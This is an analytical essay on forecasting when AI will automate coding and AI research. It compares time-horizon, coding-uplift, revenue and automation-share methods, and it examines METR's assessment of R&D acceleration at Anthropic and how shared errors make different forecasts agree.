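The AI Futures Model includes much that these formulas leave out, such as AI speeding up its own development, so its published results are a useful check. In December 2025 Kokotajlo replaced the model's superexponential trend with an exponential one and kept the other settings fixed. The AI Futures Project reported that this delayed the AC date by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with a doubling time of about four months, which matched recent systems better, gave 2030. The shorter doubling time therefore removed four of the five years of delay without any change to the threshold.

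The older *AI 2027* model was less sensitive to the choice of trend. With its parameters at their median values, it forecast the superhuman coder (SC) for January 2027 on the superexponential trend and September 2028 on the exponential one, a difference of 20 months. One likely reason is that it assumed a much larger boost to research from AI systems that could not yet automate coding, which shortens a long wait by more months than a short one.

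The largest published effect on a forecast date comes from METR's February 2026 note, in which Thomas Kwa found that changing the growth parameter alone could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of about 70 billion to move a date that far, which is far more than any two forecasters disagree. Kwa did not think the model should be so sensitive to time horizons, and suspected that the horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter.

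Changing one default setting at a time on the model's public website gives the same ranking. Raising r to 0.99 delays the AC to January 2040, and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months delays it to December 2039. Raising the threshold to the highest value the website allows delays it less than either of these changes.

The clearest test of the threshold comes from an exchange under the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, where a reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland had different dates. Lifland changed Kokotajlo's settings to his own one at a time, and the AI Futures Project's page records the results:

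| Settings | AC date |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians: 4-month doubling time, 1-year threshold | June 2028 |
| Doubling time changed to 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| Threshold also changed to 125 years | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

Multiplying the threshold by 125 delayed the forecast date by 14 months. That increase is seven doublings, which would have taken 31 months at a steady four and a half months each, so accelerating growth removed more than half of the delay. Changing the doubling time by half a month delayed the date by four months. These two settings account for nearly all of the difference between the model's dates for the two men.

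They do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts Kokotajlo and Lifland endorsed, mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland thought the biggest remaining difference was intuition. When Kokotajlo extrapolated the progress of coding agents, it seemed to him to lead to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while it felt slower to Lifland.

This test also helps explain the April revision, which moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier. Besides his lower threshold and shorter doubling time, the update used METR's version 1.1 data and added new AI systems. The AI Futures Project did not publish the effect of each change separately, but Lifland's figures allow a rough estimate. Seven extra doublings delayed the date by 14 months, or two months each, so the 1.6 doublings that Kokotajlo cut from his threshold would bring it forward by about three months.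 Even if each doubling took a steady four months, the shift would be only about six months. Changing the doubling time by half a month moved the date by four months, so Kokotajlo's cut of a month and a half would move it by about a year. The new data and the interactions between the changes would account for the rest.

Lifland's revision supports this estimate. He kept his threshold at 125 years but shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the April shift therefore probably came from evidence about the pace of progress rather than from a new view of what an AC requires.

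Changing a model's structure can move the date more than either. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, the SC date with Lifland's median parameters moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributed only about one of the five years to updated parameter estimates, mostly those for the time horizon. It attributed about two to a smaller modeled effect of AI on research before coding is automated, one to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and one to treating the computing power available for experiments as a limit on progress.

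These dates are all outdated. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected even the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The differences between the dates still show how the model behaves, though they would be smaller if the calculation started closer to the milestone.

### Errors that come together

Sensitivity tests usually change one setting and hold the others fixed, which makes the results easy to interpret but can describe a combination of beliefs that nobody holds. Kokotajlo was unsure whether he would keep the same threshold if the trend were exponential. With a steady four-month doubling time, cutting the threshold from three years to one month would have brought the date about 21 months closer. The five-year shift therefore measures the effect of the curve alone, not what he would have forecast if he had rejected superexponential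 growth.

Kokotajlo's threshold may depend on the pace of progress in another way. Lifland reports that part of Kokotajlo's reasoning involves a kind of escape velocity, in which an AC need not be able to do the longest tasks at the outset if its horizon grows fast enough to exceed the length of each task by the time it has to do it. Lifland says he does not fully understand the argument. If it is right, a forecaster who expects slower growth should also raise the threshold, and both changes would delay the date.

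The threshold also depends on the reliability level. Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree about the required horizon mostly because Kokotajlo expects a lower success rate to be enough and the relevant tasks to be shorter. Both state the requirement as an 80% horizon, so Kokotajlo's shorter threshold already reflects the lower success rate. A forecaster who combined Kokotajlo's one-year threshold with the 50% trend, on the grounds that 80% is too strict, would count the lower success rate twice. The 50% horizon is about two and a half doublings ahead of the 80% one, so this mistake would make the forecast date nine months too early at the November pace.

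Changing how METR fits its curve can move a forecast's two possible starting points, the 50% and 80% horizons, in opposite directions. For a fixed threshold, the largest corrections in METR's March 2026 note would make the forecast date about two months later if it is based on the 50% horizon and nearly four months earlier if it is based on the 80% horizon.

An error that affects both the current horizon and the threshold can leave the forecast date unchanged. Suppose METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, which overstates the current horizon by one doubling. A forecaster who chose the threshold by looking at METR's tasks and their recorded lengths would overstate it by the same amount, so the date would not move. But if the threshold came from the working time of a company's own engineers, only the horizon would be wrong, and the forecast would be 3.6 months too early.

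Evidence about the present can also rule out some combinations. Suppose AI could do 20% of coding tasks at the start of one year and 37.5% at the end, while its horizon grew eightfold. If the share follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of the horizon, its log-odds rose by 0.875. Reaching 95% would require a further rise of about 3.5, or four more eightfold increases in the horizon. Starting from a little over five hours, that gives a horizon of about ten working years. A forecaster who accepted those shares and that curve could not also believe that AI will do 95% of coding tasks only at a horizon of 125 years. However, the last few per cent could still take much longer, and estimates of the share are uncertain.

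### Shared errors and the gaps between milestones

Errors can also be common to several milestones. On a steady trend, the time between two of them is

gap = doubling time × log₂(later threshold ÷ earlier threshold)

The formula for the gap between two milestones doesn't include the current horizon, and any factor that multiplies both thresholds cancels. If every threshold should be ten times higher, all the milestones arrive a year later but stay the same distance apart. An error in the doubling time, however, changes every gap by the same proportion.

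If growth is accelerating, an error shared by both thresholds only partly cancels out of the gap between them. With an r of 0.9, milestones at one working year and 100 working years are about nine months apart. If both thresholds should be ten times higher, the first milestone arrives five and a half months later and the second less than three months later, so the gap shrinks to between six and seven months.

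A simulation that draws each threshold independently will therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about the gap. If both thresholds have a standard deviation of s doublings and a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the gap = doubling time × s × √(2(1 − ρ))

If each threshold has a standard deviation of 3 doublings and each doubling takes 3.6 months, the gap between the two milestones has a standard deviation of about 15 months when the thresholds are independent and just under five months when their correlation is 0.9. Drawing the thresholds independently could also put the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before the automated coder (AC), which their definitions do not allow.

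In its April revision, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for both the AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier. Its reasons were mostly about coding and the time horizon, so almost all of the new information was about when the sequence would begin rather than how long it would take.

The time between milestones depends more on research taste. Under the April update, Lifland noted that Kokotajlo expected AI's taste to improve faster with effective compute, using a slope of 3.0 where Lifland used 2.1. Changing only that setting from 3.0 to 2.1 lengthened the time from the AC to superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at virtually everything, from 1 year to 1.75 years. A forecaster could therefore date the AC correctly and still get the dates of later milestones wrong.

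Very long delays do change the gaps in the model. Starting from the website's default settings, delaying the AC to about 2040 makes the wait for superintelligence a little over four years. The wait is almost the same whether the delay comes from a higher r or a longer doubling time, and it seems to be this long mainly because computing power would be growing more slowly by then. Early dates also tend to come with short gaps because the project assumes that progress in coding and progress in research taste are correlated. In the December 2025 model, progress after full automation accelerated at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reached an SC in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure this relation was right, because a late AC would have far more accumulated computing power to draw on.

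The November update accounted for these connections by selecting whole simulations instead of adjusting settings one by one. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even the most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth than those selected on the November figure alone.

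Each surviving simulation has a consistent set of values for the threshold, the pace and the growth parameter, so this method avoids pairing a threshold from one view of AI progress with a curve from another. But it can only select from simulations the model already produces. If the assumptions they all share are wrong, the whole selection will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model had given the observed speed-up such a low probability.

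## Dating the same milestone on different scales

Dates based on time horizons are uncertain mainly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would have. Forecasters have tried three other scales on which the threshold may be easier to place: how much AI speeds up programmers, how much money AI companies earn, and what share of AI research AI can do. When several scales give similar dates for a milestone, the date looks better supported than if it came from only one, especially if the scales could have been wrong in different ways.

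### Extrapolating coding uplift

For coding uplift, the AI Futures Project extrapolates the gain, or uplift minus one, and assumes that it doubles at a steady pace:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. If AI was making engineers only 1.5 times as fast, the current gain was 0.5, which adds one doubling and moves the date to October 2028.

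| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | Wait | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 26 months | October 2028 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as about the lowest plausible uplift, and Anthropic's staff reported 4 in an April survey. Because the formula uses the gain, errors in the uplift estimate affect the date most when uplift is small. Raising uplift from 1.04 to 1.5 brings the date forward by 18 months, while raising it from 2 to 4 brings it forward by only eight.

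The doubling time is also based on reports from Anthropic's staff. They reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling every two months. But Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

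If staff always overstate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But if that factor had doubled between the two surveys, the corrected doubling time would be a little under five months, close to Kokotajlo's figure. The surveys also covered different groups and averaged the results differently. The first figure is a median among 30 people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean.

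### Trials and surveys of uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is to choose at random which tasks people can use AI for. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this for METR with the 16 open-source developers whose task times Tadepalli later used. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated that repeat trials could find anything from −55% to +193% if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. The first trial was therefore compatible with both large slowdowns and large speed-ups.

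A second trial began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Some developers told METR (2026) that they now chose tasks that suited AI agents. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 is the low end of this trial's estimates, which went up to 1.2.

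As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

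That figure compares two AI systems on one task, so it doesn't establish where either belongs on Kokotajlo's scale. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.5, Fable 5 gave 2.7, and the gain grew by 1.8 doublings. If Opus 4.6 gave 3, Fable 5 gave 5.4, and the gain grew by 1.1 doublings. A series of such comparisons could still produce a measured trend if speed-ups multiply, as these calculations assume, and the uplift from one of the older systems is known.

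Surveys are cheaper than trials, but people may mean different things by a speed-up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found a median self-reported change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The survey asked about value and speed separately because AI can greatly speed up work that is worth little. For example, an engineer might diagram a project's dependencies 25 times as fast with AI, but would never have bothered to draw the diagram by hand.

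Anthropic's figure of 4 is even more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings, without AI. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

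Kwa (2026) avoided self-reports and worked from the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by

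researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa put the central estimate at about 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code. If AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Coding uplift itself is much harder to estimate from the same records. If research needs coding and other work in nearly fixed proportions, researchers move their time to the other work as coding gets faster. Producing eight times the code would then require coding to be about 23 times as fast per hour. If coding can easily replace other work, researchers do more of it, and coding needs to be only about 4 times as fast. Kwa's researcher uplift hardly changes between these cases, but on Kokotajlo's scale the first is beyond the AC threshold and the second is more than two doublings short of it. Kwa concluded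 that code output is a better guide to the overall effect on research than coding uplift is.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula of Greenblatt's in which the speed of research and development is the researcher uplift (the speed-up in labour) to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power doesn't grow, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5. Forecasters who quote "2x" for AI's effect can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether they are referring to researcher uplift or the speed of research.

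### Converting capability into revenue

AI companies publish their revenue, so it is much easier to observe than uplift. The AI Futures Project relates the yearly revenue of the leading developer to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = current revenue × 10^((ECI − current ECI) ÷ 15)

Each forecaster guesses the leading company's revenue when it has just built an AC, and the formula converts that guess to an ECI score. For example, if the guess is ten times current revenue, the AC is 15 ECI points above the current level, which takes a year to reach at the August pace. Because the forecast is made in ECI points instead of calendar years, the date can be adjusted if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up its own development.

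The guess is the weak point because no company has earned revenue from an AC, and a company might keep its first one for internal research and sell little of its work. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow from tenfold a year, and its median estimate for the current rate is five- to sevenfold. At those rates, a tenfold error in the guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

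Growth in total revenue can also give a false impression of acceleration. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Tracking only the leader's revenue avoids this until a faster-growing company takes the lead and the series starts to follow its steeper growth.

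### The share of research that AI can do

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR, the one without time horizons, uses the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The automated share f follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute E:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(E ÷ E½)

E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly more capability turns into more automation. People do only the tasks that AI can't, and those tasks limit the pace, so human labour goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as far. Research then improves algorithms, and better algorithms raise effective compute:

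yearly improvement in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is the efficiency of the algorithms, L the number of human researchers and C the computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the tasks. Starting from the midpoint, 37.5%, and using the middle of Kwa's range for v, reaching 99% takes 14.6 units of growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Better algorithms were multiplying effective compute by 5 a year and more chips were multiplying it by 2.6, which together add 2.6 units a year. At that constant pace, AI reaches 99% in autumn 2031. The full simulation, in which AI speeds up research but computing power and staff grow more slowly after 2029, has a median in 2032.

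The results depend most on β and v. In the constant-pace calculation, the two ends of Kwa's range for v give dates of early 2029 and mid-2034. Kwa called the parameter values educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. Kwa could not test the model on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025. Kwa also deliberately made several conservative choices, such as leaving out full automation and superexponential growth.

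This model and the uplift extrapolation look different but rest on the same growth law. If uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), as in Kwa's model, then

uplift − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the quantity whose logarithm rises linearly in Kwa's first equation. So when effective compute grows at a steady rate, the gain doubles at regular intervals, as Kokotajlo assumed. With the middle value of v, it doubles about every nine months. The full range is 5 to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's five months at the fast end.

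The two thresholds can also go on one scale. An uplift of 20 corresponds to 95% automation, and 99% automation corresponds to an uplift of 100. With the gain doubling every nine months, going from 95% to 99% takes nearly two years. Of the four years or so between Kokotajlo's May 2028 and Kwa's 2032, almost half therefore comes from Kwa's stricter threshold, and the rest comes mostly from slower growth. (The comparison is rough, because Kwa's share covers all AI research and development, not just coding.)

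### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used three alternative anchors to estimate the effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs: time horizon, revenue and uplift. With time horizon or revenue, a forecaster chooses a threshold, and the model calculates the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. With uplift, the forecaster supplies the current uplift and its doubling time. Those two numbers fix the curve relating capability to coding output, and the model calculates the point on that curve where AI alone would be worth more than all the human engineers.

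Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. He also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an AC in mid-2027, and 60% would bring one in early 2028. His final median was November 2027, one month before the model's median of December 2027. The simple uplift calculation, which leaves out AI's effect on the pace of research, gives a later date of May 2028.

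The forecasters agreed with one another much less than Kokotajlo's three anchors did. Lifland and colleagues give these overall forecasts for the AC, all informed by the same model:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

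Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in it and possible shortages of training data. He thought he had been right to make a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, whose median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 while his own was 2030. Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

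Less than three months later, new evidence about uplift moved all of these forecasts. A METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

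The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's final estimate was that the pace had doubled for well-specified tasks, but it said that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

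METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. These estimates are the source of the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used to select simulations, and that their August model had treated as very unlikely. Raising the doubling to the power 0.8 gives almost the same number:

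2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall ratio is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. It gives 1.4 if AI caused only half of a doubling.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its broadest conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and pointed out that OpenAI had published much more detailed data.

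Anthropic had used a doubling as its own threshold. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The estimate was so close to the threshold, and so uncertain, that nobody could say with confidence which side the company was on.

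### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later reconsidered. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

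On that figure, experimental compute could explain part of the acceleration but probably not most of it. If the pace doubled and compute contributed a factor of 1.24, AI and everything else contributed a factor of 1.6. If each further doubling of compute had the same effect, Anthropic would have needed about three times its trend level of experimental compute to explain half of the acceleration. Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important, which would put AI's contribution near a factor of 1.4.

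Tadepalli also doubts that labour uplift was high enough. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 12 by October. Tadepalli calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6 in overall progress would require each researcher to work seven times as fast. If they did, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Under the same assumptions, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

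However, OpenAI's researchers were comparing current systems with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. The 1.3 is therefore a gain on top of GPT-5.2's, and total uplift must be higher. That figure is closer to METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 than to Anthropic's polls. Even so, the different baselines do not easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12, and Tadepalli suspects that asking people for a multiple encourages large answers.

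Google DeepMind's recent models provide some evidence from outside Anthropic that AI assistance does not yet determine which company is ahead. Tadepalli notes that they had caught up with the best public systems, although Google's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI assistance already determined who was ahead, the company with the strongest internal AI should have been pulling away. This evidence is limited because the companies may still be far apart on models they have not released.

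### Dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project's November update focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research. Before the update, Kokotajlo had put even odds on a SAR arriving before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the project's forecasters. Lifland and colleagues then dated it by several methods:

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
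|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | The recent rise in uplift per point | July 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point, using self-reports | The same, with staff estimates of labour uplift | December 2027 |
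| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from AI improving AI | sometime in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The earliest and latest dates are about a year and a half apart. Some of the gap arises because the filtered AI Futures Model lets automation speed up further progress, while the extrapolations of research taste and automation levels do not. The filtered model also starts from a higher level of research taste. The latest date comes from labour uplift. Lifland and colleagues thought that uplift might grow faster than a steady exponential, but that the self-reported uplift figures might be too high.

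Davidson's entry gives superintelligence in about a year, but unlike the other rows, it assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI research speeds itself up enough to keep accelerating without extra hardware. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for a software-only singularity. AI labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a limit in computing power. That counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

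In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the direction of the change in forecasts but not its full size. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, whereas all of the AI Futures Project's authors thought it likely. He also thinks much of the sudden change came from people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

### Why the scales give different dates

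Scales disagree partly because they define the milestone differently. Kwa's 99% automation is a stricter standard than an uplift of 20, and the definition of an AC uses a third standard, the choice between human and AI staff. The scales also disagree because they assume different growth laws. If uplift grows exponentially while revenue growth slows, the dates they imply will diverge even when both trends fit the past well.

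The inputs are also biased in different directions. METR's trials probably understate uplift, because enthusiastic users don't take part, and staff surveys probably overstate it. Revenue is measured accurately but also depends on prices and chip supply. Benchmarks leave out work that is hard to check, so ECI may overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful.

The AI Futures Project's comparisons of reality with *AI 2027* show how much the choice of measure can matter. In August, the project judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Uplift had achieved far less of its predicted increase than the other measures, partly because the project had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress and judged that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than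 three months had passed, and most of the change came from a new measurement of something the project had previously had to guess.

### When agreement is evidence

Two methods support each other when they are unlikely to share errors. Kokotajlo's three anchors do not meet this standard well because one person chose all the inputs. His existing expectations about the date could have influenced all three, even though he did not calculate the results in advance.

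The anchors also share a large part of the model. Each one gives a level of effective compute, and a single projection converts that level into a date. If effective compute grows a fifth more slowly than projected, the time until each predicted date becomes a quarter longer. All three dates move later together and agree as closely as before.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If n methods each have a standard deviation of s months, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

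s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC was 39 months wide, which on a bell curve means a standard deviation of about 15 months. Averaging three methods with that much uncertainty would reduce the standard deviation to about nine months if their errors were independent, but only to about 14 months if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

When three methods, each with a standard deviation of 15 months, give almost the same date for a milestone, shared assumptions are a better explanation than three accurate measurements. Any two of these methods should typically differ by about 21 months if they are independent, and by nine to ten months even if their correlation is 0.8.

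The November methods overlap differently. The research-taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the filtered model served as a check on which of its settings were plausible. Both depend on METR's estimate of the recent acceleration, and two other rows use reports from Anthropic's staff. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. If AI caused half of the acceleration there instead of four fifths, several of the 2027 dates would move later together.

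Kwa's model is also based on the AI Futures Model and takes its parameter ranges partly from existing forecasts, so the two are less independent than their different structures suggest. They still show that the conclusion does not depend on time horizons or on full automation. This is a useful check on the structure of a forecast, but it adds little evidence about the inputs.

### How much weight each scale deserves

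The AI Futures Project runs its model separately with each anchor and mixes the results using weights that each forecaster chooses. For example, if a forecaster gives uplift half the weight and the other two anchors a quarter each, and the runs give a 60%, 40% and 20% chance respectively of an AC by the end of 2028, the mixture gives 45%. Agreement between the methods does not make the mixture more certain, which is sensible when they share so many assumptions.

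Uplift gets the most weight because its threshold is clearer and because the project's forecasters expect it to grow more nearly exponentially with capability than time horizons do. They concede that time horizons are easier to measure. The table compares the two sources of uncertainty, using a range for current uplift from 1.2, the upper end of the result from METR's second trial, to 4, the figure from Anthropic's April survey.

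| Scale | Uncertainty about the current value | Uncertainty about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift, doubling every 5 months | 1.2 to 4: 20 months | 20 to 32: 3.5 months |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | a factor of two each way: 7 months | 1 to 125 working years: 25 months |

Switching to uplift therefore replaces uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the starting point. The total uncertainty is somewhat smaller, though part of the range from 1.2 to 4 reflects real differences between open-source developers and Anthropic's staff, and the doubling time of uplift is also uncertain.

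In February, Kwa proposed replacing time horizons with uplift, arguing that even rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower ranges. One of the AI Futures Model's developers was sceptical, mainly because there was so little evidence about current uplift or the shape of its trend. After talking it over, they agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

The evidence has improved since then, but not enough to settle the question. METR's November pilot measured a difference between two models on one task. Its assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of progress but relied on judgment to decide how much of it was due to AI. Uplift has the advantage that experiments can reduce its main uncertainty, whereas no experiment on current systems can show whether an AC needs a time horizon of one year or 125 years. METR could repeat the fixed-task trial with more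 tasks and more models, and at companies other than Anthropic.

Until then, the weights should reflect how much separate evidence each method adds. A forecaster who averaged the seven dates in the November table would count METR's estimate and Anthropic's self-reports several times each. Grouping the rows by the evidence they depend on and weighting each group once would be better. The group based on METR's 80% estimate would still depend on a judgment whose main evidence only METR and Anthropic have seen.
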